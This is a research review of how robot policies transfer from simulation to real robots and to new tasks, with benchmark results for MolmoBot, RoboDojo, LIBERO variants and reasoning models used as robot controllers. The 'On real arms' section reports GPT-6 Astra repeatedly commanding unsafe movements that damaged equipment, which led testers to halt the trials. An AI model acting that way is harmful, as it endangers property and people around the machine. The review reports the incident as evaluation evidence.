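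In this scheme, sweeping with a brush is a list of poses for the brush, and hammering is a list of poses for a different object. Both lists are new, but the policy has already practised reaching poses throughout the robot's workspace, so much of the test is interpolation in Kirk and colleagues' terms. Sweeping and hammering still count as new tasks by Gao and colleagues' standard, because an expert would have to move differently. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the robot crossed a task gap depends on which one is used.

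The real-world test covered 24 tasks with 12 tools, including hammers, markers, spatulas and screwdrivers, and the robot attempted each task five times. The policy handled many of these unfamiliar tools well but did worse with thin or heavy ones. For example, it did better with a 36-gram hammer than with a 331-gram mallet. In 43.7% of failures, the vision software lost track of the tool, and in another 34.5%, the robot dropped it.

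In simulation, training for a general goal produced a more adaptable policy than training on single tasks. Kedia and colleagues trained six specialist policies, each on one tool and one movement. The general policy matched the specialists on their own tasks without having trained on them. When the researchers changed the movement or swapped the tool for another of the same type, the specialists' performance fell sharply, while the general policy's stayed high.

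However, a person had to demonstrate every real task on video, and software extracted the list of poses for the robot to follow. The policy had no further training, but the test was not zero-shot in the stricter sense that also rules out demonstrations. The demonstration showed where the brush should go, and the robot worked out how to hold and turn it. With this ability, a robot working on an engine could copy a mechanic's movements with an unfamiliar spanner, but it could not decide which bolt to loosen first.

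The score is the share of poses that the tool reached to within 2 centimetres, so it also doesn't measure whether the nail went in or the table was clean. A spanner can pass through every correct pose and still leave a head bolt too loose. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that following the poses doesn't guarantee a finished task, especially when the task requires force.

### Policies trained on real robots

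A policy that learns only from real robots faces no reality gap, so its failures on new tasks are easier to interpret. But its developers may not know which tasks are new, as with Physical Intelligence's π0.7. The company behind Liber-0, another model trained on real data, reports a success rate of 36% across 60 tasks. That average depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks, so it can't be compared directly with MolmoBot's 79%.

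A common benchmark avoids that problem by giving every policy the same tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks for two-armed robots. Four of the five groups of simulated tasks test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, and tolerance of changes in the scene, and policies receive 100 demonstrations of each of these 34 tasks. The fifth group, called Open, has eight tasks with no demonstrations. These tasks pair skills that occur elsewhere in the training data with new goals.

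The best of the 30 policies in the simulated tests averaged 8.8% when the researchers froze their leaderboard in July 2026. People steering the same simulated robot averaged 76%, so the tasks were feasible.

The Open tasks directly measure the task gap within a simulator. The best policy on them, π0.5, had a success rate of 1.7%, compared with an average of 8.2% across the four groups of tasks it had practised. Greater difficulty can't easily explain the drop, because people did slightly better on the Open tasks (80%) than on the others (75%). The drop is only 6.5 percentage points because π0.5 also failed most of the practised tasks, but it amounts to about four fifths of its success rate on those tasks.

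RoboDojo also shows that policies trained with little randomization can do much worse when the scene changes. For the 12 tasks that test tolerance of changes, the demonstrations came from a standard scene, supplemented by 100 simple examples in varied scenes. The researchers then changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects in half of the tests. π0.5's score, which gives credit for partial progress, fell from 20.9 to 5.8. The policy with the highest score in the standard scene fell from 22.0 to 1.6. These losses occurred entirely in simulation, so a policy can be fragile even without the move to a real robot.

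In the real-world tests, policies learned from 100 real demonstrations of each task and then attempted the same tasks on the same kinds of robot, so there was no reality gap or task gap. The best of the ten policies, again π0.5, succeeded in only 12.8% of attempts. People steering the robots succeeded every time, which shows that the hardware was capable of the tasks. A low score on a new real-world task may therefore mean that the policy was already poor at the tasks it was trained on.

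Chen and colleagues noticed that policies failed the simulated precision tasks partly because many went through the motion of inserting a key even after failing to line it up with the lock. Likewise, a robot that keeps turning its wrench after the socket has slipped off would fail on both the petrol engine and the diesel.

RoboDojo's real tasks are not copies of its simulated ones, and the policies are trained separately for each set, so it doesn't measure the reality gap. It does show that a policy's rank in simulation can be a poor guide to its rank on real robots. Of the ten policies tested on both, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on the real robots.

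### The four cells filled in

The table sorts these results into the four cells of the engine test. "Practised" means the policy trained on that kind of task, even if the objects or rooms were new. A dash means the study has no comparable result.

| System | Training data | Practised, simulator | Practised, real | New, simulator | New, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin and colleagues' object detector | Simulated | – | 38 of 40 | – | – |
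| OpenAI's hand | Simulated | – | 20% to 60% | – | – |
| MolmoBot, picking and placing | Simulated | 64% | 79% | – | – |
| MolmoBot, doors | Simulated | 78% | 2 of 9 | – | – |
| Zero-HLM, banana job, 100 demonstrations | Simulated | 39% | 35% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues' world-action model | Simulated | – | 35% | – | – |
| SimToolReal | Simulated | – | – | Equal to specialists | 24 tasks, each with a video |
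| π0.5 in RoboDojo, simulated tests | Simulated | 8% | – | 2% | – |
| π0.5 in RoboDojo, real tests | Real | – | 13% | – | – |
| π0.7 | Real | – | – | – | Some tasks with coaching |
| Liber-0 | Real | – | – | – | 36% |

The last column is the relevant one for the diesel engine. Among the policies that learned their movements in simulation, only SimToolReal has an entry there, and it needed a video of every task. Most of the progress since the Rubik's cube has been in performing practised tasks on real robots, where policies now handle many objects and rooms instead of one cube.

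The table also shows that the reality gap depends on the task. It was about 4 points for the banana and more than 50 for the doors, although both figures come from few real attempts. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how much a policy will lose on another.

### Levine's case for real data

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, doubts that simulation can fill the last column. His essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) compares substitutes for real robot data to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but does neither job very well. The substitutes include simulation, videos of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers. Levine's company collects real robot data, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

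Levine argues that a substitute for real data, such as simulation, is useful only for behaviour that meets three conditions: the real robot can do it, the substitute can represent it, and the difference between the two does not spoil what the model learns. He expects fewer behaviours to qualify as models improve, because a more capable model can more easily tell simulated data from real data and learn to behave differently in each. Engineers can hide the telltale details from the model, but then it has less information. Levine still accepts substitutes as a supplement to a large body of real experience.

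MolmoBot is the best evidence against a sweeping version of Levine's argument. It was trained without real robot data and did twice as well as a model trained on thousands of hours of it. But picking up rigid objects meets all three of Levine's conditions, so success there is consistent with his argument. His argument also implies that transfer should be harder where contact and force matter, and the results for doors fit that.

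The successful systems also hide information in the way he describes. Ai2 froze the part of MolmoBot that processes images, partly to keep it from adapting to the quirks of simulated images. SimToolReal's policy gets no images, only the poses of the tool and a rough box around its handle. This largely removes the visual difference between simulation and reality, but the policy has no information about its surroundings, so the robot may hit other objects on a cluttered table.

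In Zero-HLM, adding 100 real demonstrations to 800 simulated ones lowered the average success rate from 66.7% to 53.3%. A smaller experiment in the paper suggests why. Yang and colleagues mixed 25 real demonstrations of picking up a banana with 25 simulated ones from a different part of the table, and the robot succeeded in six of ten attempts. When they replaced the simulated pictures with real ones and left the recorded movements unchanged, it succeeded in all ten. The simulated movements were evidently good enough, and the mismatch between the pictures had caused the failures. Levine might welcome this explanation, but if it is right, better rendering could solve a problem that he regards as a basic weakness of substitutes.

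None of these studies tests Levine's prediction about more capable models. A test would train models of increasing size on the same simulated data and check whether the larger ones lose more performance when they move to a real robot. RoboDojo's low scores don't settle the matter either, because they show that 100 real demonstrations per task are not enough, and Levine has far larger collections in mind.

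Training in simulation may prepare a robot for some steps of work on an engine but not others. Lifting off a cover or laying out pistons resembles the work that MolmoBot learned entirely in simulation. Pressing a soft gasket into place is unlike that work, and *MolmoB0T* lists deformable objects and tasks that depend heavily on contact among the things its simulator doesn't yet cover.

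## Reasoning models trained or tested as robot controllers

SimToolReal's hand could use an unfamiliar tool only after a person had shown it on video where the tool should go. A large language model has roughly the opposite problem, since it can explain how to rebuild a V6 diesel from reading about similar engines but has never held a spanner. In 2026, several groups connected such models directly to robot arms. This created robot-use agents, which are general reasoning models that operate a robot as a tool, one movement command at a time.

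### From camera image to gripper pose

Tang and colleagues use a simple version of the control loop.

1. The model receives images from two or three cameras, along with numbers for the position, orientation and opening of each gripper.
2. It reasons about them in text, typically for about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. It ends its answer with the change it wants in each number, such as lowering the right gripper by 5 centimetres and closing it.
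4. A conventional program works out which joint angles would put the gripper there, and a controller drives the motors until the gripper arrives or something blocks it.
5. The model receives new images and numbers. Its earlier observations and reasoning stay in its context, so it can notice that a grasp has failed and try something else.

The model doesn't command joints or motors directly, so it doesn't need data on the arm's weight or the friction in its elbow. The controller handles both, which removes part of the reality gap before training starts. Changing robots is also easier, because engineers mostly rewrite the robot's description in the prompt. A policy that outputs joint angles would need retraining for an arm with different joints.

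But the interface also lacks some of the information and control that a mechanic relies on. The model can command a position but not a force. If it commands a quarter turn of a wrench and the wrench stops halfway, the next observation shows only that the gripper fell short. A tight bolt and a jammed socket could produce the same numbers. The model also can't react while the arm is moving, and the arm waits while the model reasons, which takes about four seconds per round even on very fast hardware.

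Tang and colleagues also tell the model in the prompt that the episode will end automatically once the task is done. The model therefore doesn't have to judge whether it has finished, although making that judgment is one of the harder parts of rebuilding an engine.

Other groups give the model more help. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) add a vision program that finds any object the model names, and depth cameras that measure where it is. Their model can read an object's coordinates instead of estimating them from a picture, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Tang and colleagues.

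### Learning from success and failure alone

Tang and colleagues started with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. The model received no demonstrations, and its reward was 1 if the simulator detected success and 0 otherwise.

The model attempts each task eight times from the same starting state. If *R* is the reward for one attempt, then

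advantage = (*R* − average *R* of the eight attempts) / (standard deviation of *R* across the eight)

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt, both reasoning and commands, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 1/8. The success is 7/8 above the average and each failure is 1/8 below it, so the success has seven times as much influence as any one failure. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

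The base model succeeded about 2% of the time on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and 0.4% of the time on the fourth, LIBERO-Long, whose tasks take more steps. If the tasks within each group were equally hard, only about 15 in 100 sets of eight attempts would contain a success on the first three groups, and about 3 in 100 on LIBERO-Long. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the other three groups first and added LIBERO-Long once the model had begun to succeed at it. By the end of this stage, the model had learned from about 230,000 attempts.

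The Qwen model's success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% with the same interface at its highest reasoning effort. π0.5, which had trained on demonstrations of every LIBERO task, scored 96.9%. However, it does far worse than the Qwen model when given a new instruction in a familiar scene.

### How far the practice carried

The most informative results come from models trained only on LIBERO. These models had trained on all four LIBERO task groups for every test except LIBERO-Long, for which they had trained only on the other three.

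| Test | What was new | Base model | After LIBERO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks | 0.4% | 39.0% |
| RoboDojo, picking up an object | Simulator, two-armed robot, task | 10.7% | 39.9% |
| RoboDojo, aligning blocks | Simulator, two-armed robot, task | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| RoboLab-120, 120 tabletop tasks | Simulator, gripper, tasks | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Picking up and aligning on a real robot | Real world, two-armed robot, tasks | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

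The gain was largest on LIBERO-Long, but that test used the same simulator and robot as training. Transfer to the two RoboDojo tasks was uneven. Success at picking up an object nearly quadrupled, while success at pushing three blocks into a row with a set square rose by only four points, which could be due to chance with at most 200 attempts per model. Most LIBERO tasks involve picking something up and hardly any involve pushing with a tool, so Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would explain the difference.

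On RoboLab-120, the gains were mostly in the easier tasks. Success rose from 5.2% to 28.6% on tasks labeled simple and from 1.2% to 3.5% on tasks labeled complex.

The last row of the table is the closest match to the real diesel engine case, because the setting, the robot and the task all changed together. The trained model succeeded in only 7 of 30 attempts, but the base model never succeeded, and chance would rarely produce such a difference. Six of the seven successes were pickups. The tasks were new in that the model had not practised them under those instructions, but it had lifted many other objects in simulation. For the engine robot, the equivalent might be loosening the diesel's ordinary bolts rather than setting its injection timing.

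### The 18 successes in 30 trials

Tang and colleagues give more prominence to another result, in which their final model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on the same real robot. Before those trials, they trained it further in simulation on RoboDojo's pickup and alignment tasks, the same two kinds of task as in the real test. The result therefore shows transfer from simulation to a real robot, but not to new kinds of task.

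The study reports both tasks in both settings for all three versions of the model.

| Version | Pickup, simulator | Pickup, real | Alignment, simulator | Alignment, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.7% | 0 of 20 | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Trained on LIBERO | 39.9% | 6 of 20 | 17.0% | 1 of 10 |
| Trained on LIBERO and these two tasks | 71.2% | 12 of 20 | 78.8% | 6 of 10 |

Both trained versions scored roughly 10 to 20 points lower on the real robot than in simulation. The real robot and some of the objects differed from the simulated ones, so this drop isn't a clean measure of the reality gap. The choice of training tasks had a much larger effect. Direct practice raised simulated alignment from 17% to 79%, after practice on 40 other tasks had barely changed it.

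The final model's results on the full RoboDojo benchmark are much weaker evidence of a general skill. It succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, compared with 1 for the base model. Fifteen of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. On the other 40 tasks, it succeeded in 6 of 520 attempts, or about 1%. In 370 of the 540 attempts, the model failed because it had filled its context, so its real ability may be higher than its score. But it filled its context partly because it needed so much text and so many movements to make progress.

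Tang and colleagues also gave the final model two tasks unlike anything in its simulated training. In one, it made a simple line drawing of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* on a whiteboard. In the other, it had to test whether a solution was alkaline. It chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, and the solution turned pink.

The choice of phenolphthalein must have come from the base model, because nothing in LIBERO or RoboDojo teaches chemistry. The simulated training could have taught the model to handle the bottle and the marker. It is unclear how much the model worked out for itself, since it succeeded at these jobs only after the researchers had described the robot and the task in detail in the prompt. Unlike Gick and Holyoak's hint, a long prompt may also reveal part of the solution. Tang and colleagues give no success rate for either job, so these examples don't show how reliably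 the model can do them.

### Practice in thousands of scenes

More varied training tasks might help if a few dozen give uneven transfer. In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10,807 simulated scenes from videos of real robots at work. An AI coding agent reconstructed each scene, wrote a program to check for success and showed that the task was possible. A separate agent then looked for mistakes, such as objects passing through one another. The researchers dropped tasks that differed only in camera angle, appearance or the arrangement of objects, and held back 500 of the rest for testing.

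In these scenes, the model writes short programs that command the robot, instead of choosing one pose at a time. GPT-6 Astra worked through the training scenes and produced about 17,000 recordings. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to imitate them. On the 500 held-out tasks, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. Most of the improvement was on single-arm tasks, where the rate rose from 2.0% to 40.5%, while on two-arm tasks it rose from zero to 8.3%.

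The fine-tuned model also completed tasks in three other simulators and on a real Franka arm without further training. These results show that some transfer is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The Franka was also a familiar type of robot, because about 4,000 of the simulated scenes use one.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the simulator. The model was copying GPT-6 Astra, which solved 54.6% of the held-out tasks itself, so some of what it learned was Astra's way of controlling a robot. Tang and colleagues used no teacher, so their smaller experiment is better evidence about simulated practice. The 10,000 scenes are also suitable for reinforcement learning, which would remove the teacher's influence.

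### Models with no known robot training

Some models can control a robot without any training from their testers. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, outsiders can't rule out that the models practiced earlier, either in simulation or on robot data.

*Claude Plays Robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al.), published by Anthropic in July 2026, tested 12 models on simulated robots. Newer models got further through LIBERO's tasks, but *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks in full when they controlled the arm directly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) adds that direct control was less reliable than indirect control, in which a model writes code or trains a separate policy to move the robot. Four months after the Anthropic study, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% on LIBERO. The low figures therefore no longer describe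 what the best models can do, although the two studies used different interfaces.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard at the time.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of changes in the scene | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
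| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open (no demonstrations for any policy) | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 was better at precise work and long sequences, for which it had demonstrations, but nearly useless on the Open tasks, for which it had none. GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations of any task and did about as well on the Open tasks as on most others. It solved equations with blocks in 40% of attempts, a task at which no public policy succeeded. However, it failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack, which the best policy managed 59% of the time. Rebuilding an engine would require both abilities, because a mechanic has to work out what an unfamiliar part is for and then fit it to within a fraction of a millimetre.

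The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra in one respect, because its prompt described each task and the stages that earn credit, and included general advice on operating the robot. The other policies had none of this. But two other language models given the same text, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, averaged only 0.9% and 1.9%, so broad knowledge and good instructions are not enough to control a robot.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what made GPT-6 Astra so much better than GPT-5.5. Tang and colleagues suggest that stronger spatial reasoning and practice at operating computers from screenshots may have helped. Both would be transfer from outside robotics, but training on robot data could have produced the same scores.

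Zhang and colleagues also showed GPT-6 Astra an example of each task in a different arrangement. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate was 22.9% without an example, 17.9% with a picture example and 12.9% with a written one. The examples may have lowered the success rate because the model could usually work out what to do without them and sometimes copied positions that were wrong for the new arrangement.

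### On real arms

The simulated results did not carry over safely to real robots. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-world tests of GPT-6 Astra because it kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. No one was hurt. They kept 33 trials across 12 tasks, and one trial, which involved stacking bowls, was a full success. These trials are a selective sample from an unfinished test, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. In a workshop, though, damaging its own equipment would count as a failure for a robot, whatever its average score.

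Leet and colleagues completed a larger test, in which nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled a real two-armed robot. Each model attempted six RoboDojo tasks 20 times, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Software limited how far an arm could move in one action, which reduced the risk of damage. Attempts could earn partial credit. In one task, for example, placing each of three objects in a safe earned 25%, and closing the lid earned the last 25%.

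The best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged about 48%, a score that includes partial progress. They usually got part of the way through a task, then ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Results varied greatly by task. The five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but in 180 attempts at standing up fallen bottles, the nine models raised a single bottle six times and never raised two.

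GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video, including its own. Checks by people would make the scores more convincing.

The stronger models were better at checking the results of their actions, which looks like a general skill. The bowls had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether it was holding one or had closed on nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper slightly to find out, while the weaker ones often trusted the reading and let go of bowls they were holding securely. This kind of checking was among the very general habits at the far end of the ladder of novelty, and it would be just as useful with a gasket or a head bolt.

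Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. This is good evidence of rapid recent progress but a poor basis for a forecast, because it covers only four months and a score with a maximum of 100% can double only once more from 48%.

Allowing plenty of time can also change the result. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia, Lin and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra could also write its own control programs. The model succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of five tasks, which included assembly and folding a towel, but it could take tens of minutes.

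A model's success also depends on the software around it. Pikus and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on ten real tasks, mostly simpler than those in RoboDojo. It succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with their object-finding software and in 11 of 30 with another group's harness. Some apparent lack of physical skill may therefore be difficulty judging distance from a flat image.

### New skill or old knowledge

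Simulated training may improve a model like Qwen by teaching it a new skill, or by teaching it to use what it already knew from pretraining, as Gick and Holyoak's hint did for their students. These explanations lead to different expectations for the diesel. If the simulator teaches a skill, the limits of that skill depend on what the robot practised. If it mainly brings out existing knowledge, a little practice could improve performance on nearly any machine the base model has read about.

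Pikus and colleagues provide the best evidence of a new skill because they examined planning and movement separately. They first tested Qwen 3.6 27B, a slightly older model, on a two-arm version of RoboLab-120. The base model's plan named the right objects and destination in the right order in 95% of scenes, but the model completed only 8.3% of scenes. Of its movement commands, 36% were correct, 32% were physically impossible, 15% had the right purpose but the wrong pose, and 16% were pointless, such as carrying motions with an empty gripper.

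They then trained the model in simulation on 40 deliberately simple tasks, such as stacking and moving objects. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they gave partial credit for approaching, grasping and lifting an object. After training, 85% of the model's movement commands were correct and it completed 74.0% of the tasks. Its plans largely matched the base model's. In one scene, both versions planned to pick up a box of butter. The base model closed its gripper 6 millimetres above the box, whereas the trained model lowered its fingertips to the table on either side of it.

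Success on the ten real tasks rose from 5 of 30 trials to 29 of 30. The training had included lifting and placing, but none of these tasks. Evidently, a model can learn movements in simulation and use them for new goals in the real world. The trained model also passed a test tube from one arm to the other in mid-air and played a checkmating move on a chessboard, but Pikus and colleagues present these as examples, without success rates.

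On the other explanation, the base model already had the information that a gripper must go around a box but failed to use it. This is hard to rule out, because Tang and colleagues' base model succeeded in 1.6% of attempts. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, a hundred attempts at a task would include at least one success about 80% of the time. Training might then have made a rare success common without adding anything new.

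For some tasks, though, Pikus and colleagues found that the model never succeeded, even in hundreds of attempts. They obtained successful examples by returning to the most promising partial attempts and trying different continuations. The model produced every movement in those examples, but it had never put them together in a working order. This supports a position between the two explanations, in which the model could already make the necessary movements and training taught it to combine them.

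Tang and colleagues' LIBERO-trained model seems to rely on existing knowledge, because it does much worse when its reasoning is cut short. When it was set to think for about 860 tokens per round instead of 3,230, its success rate fell from 74.4% to 21.9%, and on LIBERO-Long from 53.2% to 2.5%. A practised motor habit should not need that much thought, so the model must be working out most movements afresh, using abilities it probably had before that training. GPT-6 Astra also depends on reasoning, and its LIBERO score falls from 80.6% to 49.3% when its reasoning effort is set to medium.

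But the base model could also reason at full length, and it succeeded only 1.6% of the time. The trained model succeeded 21.9% of the time, almost 14 times as often, with about a quarter of the reasoning it had used in training. It had never practised with short reasoning, which may partly explain why its success rate fell. The most natural reading is that the simulator taught the model how to reason about movement, which is a skill even though the model exercises it in words. For instance, it may have learned to turn a position in an image into a coordinate for the gripper.

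The breadth of what these models can do seems to come mostly from pretraining. They did not learn chemistry or chess in either simulator, and Tang and colleagues' model scored about the same on nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and images before and after its robot training. The movement skill looks much narrower, judging by how little practice on LIBERO helped with the set square. If so, a reasoning model might plan a diesel rebuild from what it has read and carry out the steps that resemble its simulated practice, but fail at steps that need a movement it has never tried.

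Neither training study included an active control group, which proved useful in research on chess lessons. Tang and colleagues could train a second copy of Qwen for as long on operating a computer from screenshots, then test it on the same real robot. If that copy also began to pick up objects, the improvement would be due less to training on simulated robots than to long practice at looking, acting and correcting mistakes.

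## Tests that tell a skill from a shortcut

A robot policy can score nearly 100% on a benchmark by learning one motion for each scene. Suppose a simulator always mounts the petrol engine on the same stand and always gives the same work order. The policy may learn to move the gripper 30 centimetres forward, turn the wrench and pull back whenever the camera shows this stand. As long as the engine stays in the same place, this shortcut produces the same movements as real skill at finding and loosening bolts, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

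LIBERO, the benchmark on which Tang and colleagues trained their reasoning model, allows many shortcuts of this kind. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes each LIBERO task by an instruction, a background, a set of objects, their starting positions and a rule for success. The standard test differs from training only in the starting positions, and by so little that a person would hardly notice.

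Zhou and colleagues tested policies trained on LIBERO by changing the tasks. In one training task, the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement. A policy could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when given a single instruction to do both.

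These examples show that the shortcut exists, but not how common it is. To measure that, the researchers built LIBERO-Pro, a version of the benchmark that changes one part of each task at a time.

### New instructions in a familiar scene

Tang and colleagues used four of LIBERO-Pro's changes to compare their reasoning model with π0.5. Both models had trained on LIBERO, π0.5 by imitating demonstrations and the reasoning model by trial and error.

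| Change to the task | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Average of the four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |

π0.5 loses most of its ability when a new task or swapped positions require a different movement. It tends to carry out the task it practised in that scene, whatever the new instruction is. It performs almost as well as before when the instruction is reworded or the objects are restyled, changes that leave the practised movement correct. The 95.8% for reworded instructions therefore doesn't show that π0.5 is good with language, because a policy that ignores its instructions would also do well on that test and would fail on new tasks, as π0.5 does.

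The reasoning model loses about 17 points on each of the changes that require a new movement. It loses 14 points when the objects look different, far more than π0.5 does. Its higher average depends on weighting all four changes equally. A factory that repeats one job with parts of varying colour would do better with π0.5.

Tang and colleagues took π0.5's scores from earlier papers. Differences in procedure could explain a gap of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.75% and 57.4%.

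The new tasks in LIBERO-Pro are also not very new, because Zhou and colleagues built them from objects and actions that appear in training. The equivalent for the engine robot would be removing the alternator from a petrol engine on which it had always removed the water pump. The 57.4% is good evidence that the reasoning model can direct a practised movement at a different object when told to, but little evidence of how it would handle a larger change, such as a switch from petrol to diesel engines.

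### Changes to the camera, the robot and the wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mostly changes what a policy perceives and keeps its task the same. The benchmark has 10,030 variations of LIBERO tasks in seven categories. The table shows the paper's first results for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
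| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Both policies' performance drops most when the arm starts in a different pose, even though the objects and the goal are the same. We would expect this if a policy has learned a path from a familiar starting point more than it has learned how to reach an object.

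The policies did more than replay memorized motions, however. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero, but three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts with only the camera on the robot's wrist. The images evidently guide the movement, at least near the object, even if the policy has memorized where to start looking.

A policy can succeed on a reworded instruction by ignoring it, so Fei and colleagues checked the wording results separately by giving OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. On the LIBERO tasks that involve picking up different objects, its success rate hardly changed. When they kept the scene the same but asked for another object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate dropped almost to zero. Blank and altered work orders would be just as useful for testing the engine robot, and easy to try.

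Across all of LIBERO-Plus, Tang and colleagues report that π0.5 loses 11.2 points and their reasoning model loses 12.2. That leaves π0.5 well ahead, at about 86% against 62%. The two benchmarks therefore rank the policies in opposite orders, and a company could choose whichever one favoured its product.

The meaning of a good LIBERO-Plus score also depends on how the policy was trained. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with the same kinds of variation as the test and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, mostly because it did better when the camera changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports almost the same score, 80.0%, for a policy trained only on standard LIBERO. That policy had to handle unfamiliar kinds of change, while the retrained OpenVLA-OFT had practised them. *RoboSeed* also cautions against comparing a policy's scores across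 categories, because the changes in some categories may be harder than in others.

### Keeping the test out of the training

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by not letting policies train on the test simulator. They argue that when training and test scenes are nearly identical, policies adapt to the simulator's quirks, and scores quickly approach the maximum without showing whether the policies can do anything else. They test policies trained on recordings of real robots, which attempt 120 simulated tasks ten times each.

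On these tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. This version differed from the one in the LIBERO tests, and its result suggests that the other version's near-total failure on LIBERO-Pro came from training on LIBERO's fixed scenes rather than from a general inability to follow instructions. Tang and colleagues' final model scored 37.3%, a lead of 9 points, compared with 57 points on new tasks in LIBERO-Pro. The test also switched π0.5 from real images to simulated ones. Tang and colleagues' model had trained only in simulation, partly on the same software that RoboLab uses, so only RoboLab's tasks and scenes were new to it.

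RoboLab records mistakes as well as successes. In one attempt, the robot mistakenly put an orange in the bin before completing the task correctly, an error that a success rate alone would not show. Yang and colleagues also found that π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when they made the instructions vaguer. They take this as a sign of weak reasoning, since a policy that understood a task should do it equally well however the request was phrased. This standard may be too strict, because a vague instruction can leave out information that even a person would want.

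A simulated test of this kind is useful only if it predicts real performance. RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much each policy's performance differs between simulation and the real world.

Banning one simulator does not stop near-copies of test tasks from getting into the training data by another route. To find them, engineers can search for training examples that have a similar instruction, the same objects, a similar layout or the same success criterion as a test task, which are the parts of a task that Zhou and colleagues list. They should also compare the movements, because a task with a different name may need the same path. Lifting the valve cover off a diesel engine, for example,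 could take almost the same movements as lifting one off a petrol engine.

A search of this kind found the two air-fryer episodes in π0.7's data. Chen and colleagues took a simpler precaution with RoboDojo by collecting its extra demonstrations in varied scenes from pick-and-place jobs unrelated to the test tasks.

Engineers could measure the overlap between training and test tasks more directly by finding the training motion closest to each test task and replaying it with the robot's cameras off. If the replay succeeds, the test task can't distinguish skill from memory, and they should replace it.

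### Separating the kinds of novelty

LIBERO-Pro changes parts of a task within one simulator. Felix and Yanase propose a broader test, which they have not yet run, with four conditions:

- a new object in a familiar place
- a familiar task in a new place
- a new task in a familiar place
- a new combination of task and place.

Researchers would measure the robot's performance in each condition, both in simulation and in the real world. For the engine robot, the conditions might be an unfamiliar make of alternator in the usual workshop, the usual petrol engine in another workshop, a diesel in the usual workshop, and a diesel in another workshop. If the robot failed only with the diesel, in both workshops, the cause would be the engine rather than the workshop.

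Felix and Yanase also plan to leave each task out of training for at least one evaluation. Researchers could then compare a policy that had practised a task with one that had not, on the same task. Without this comparison, a low score on new tasks may only mean that the new tasks were harder.

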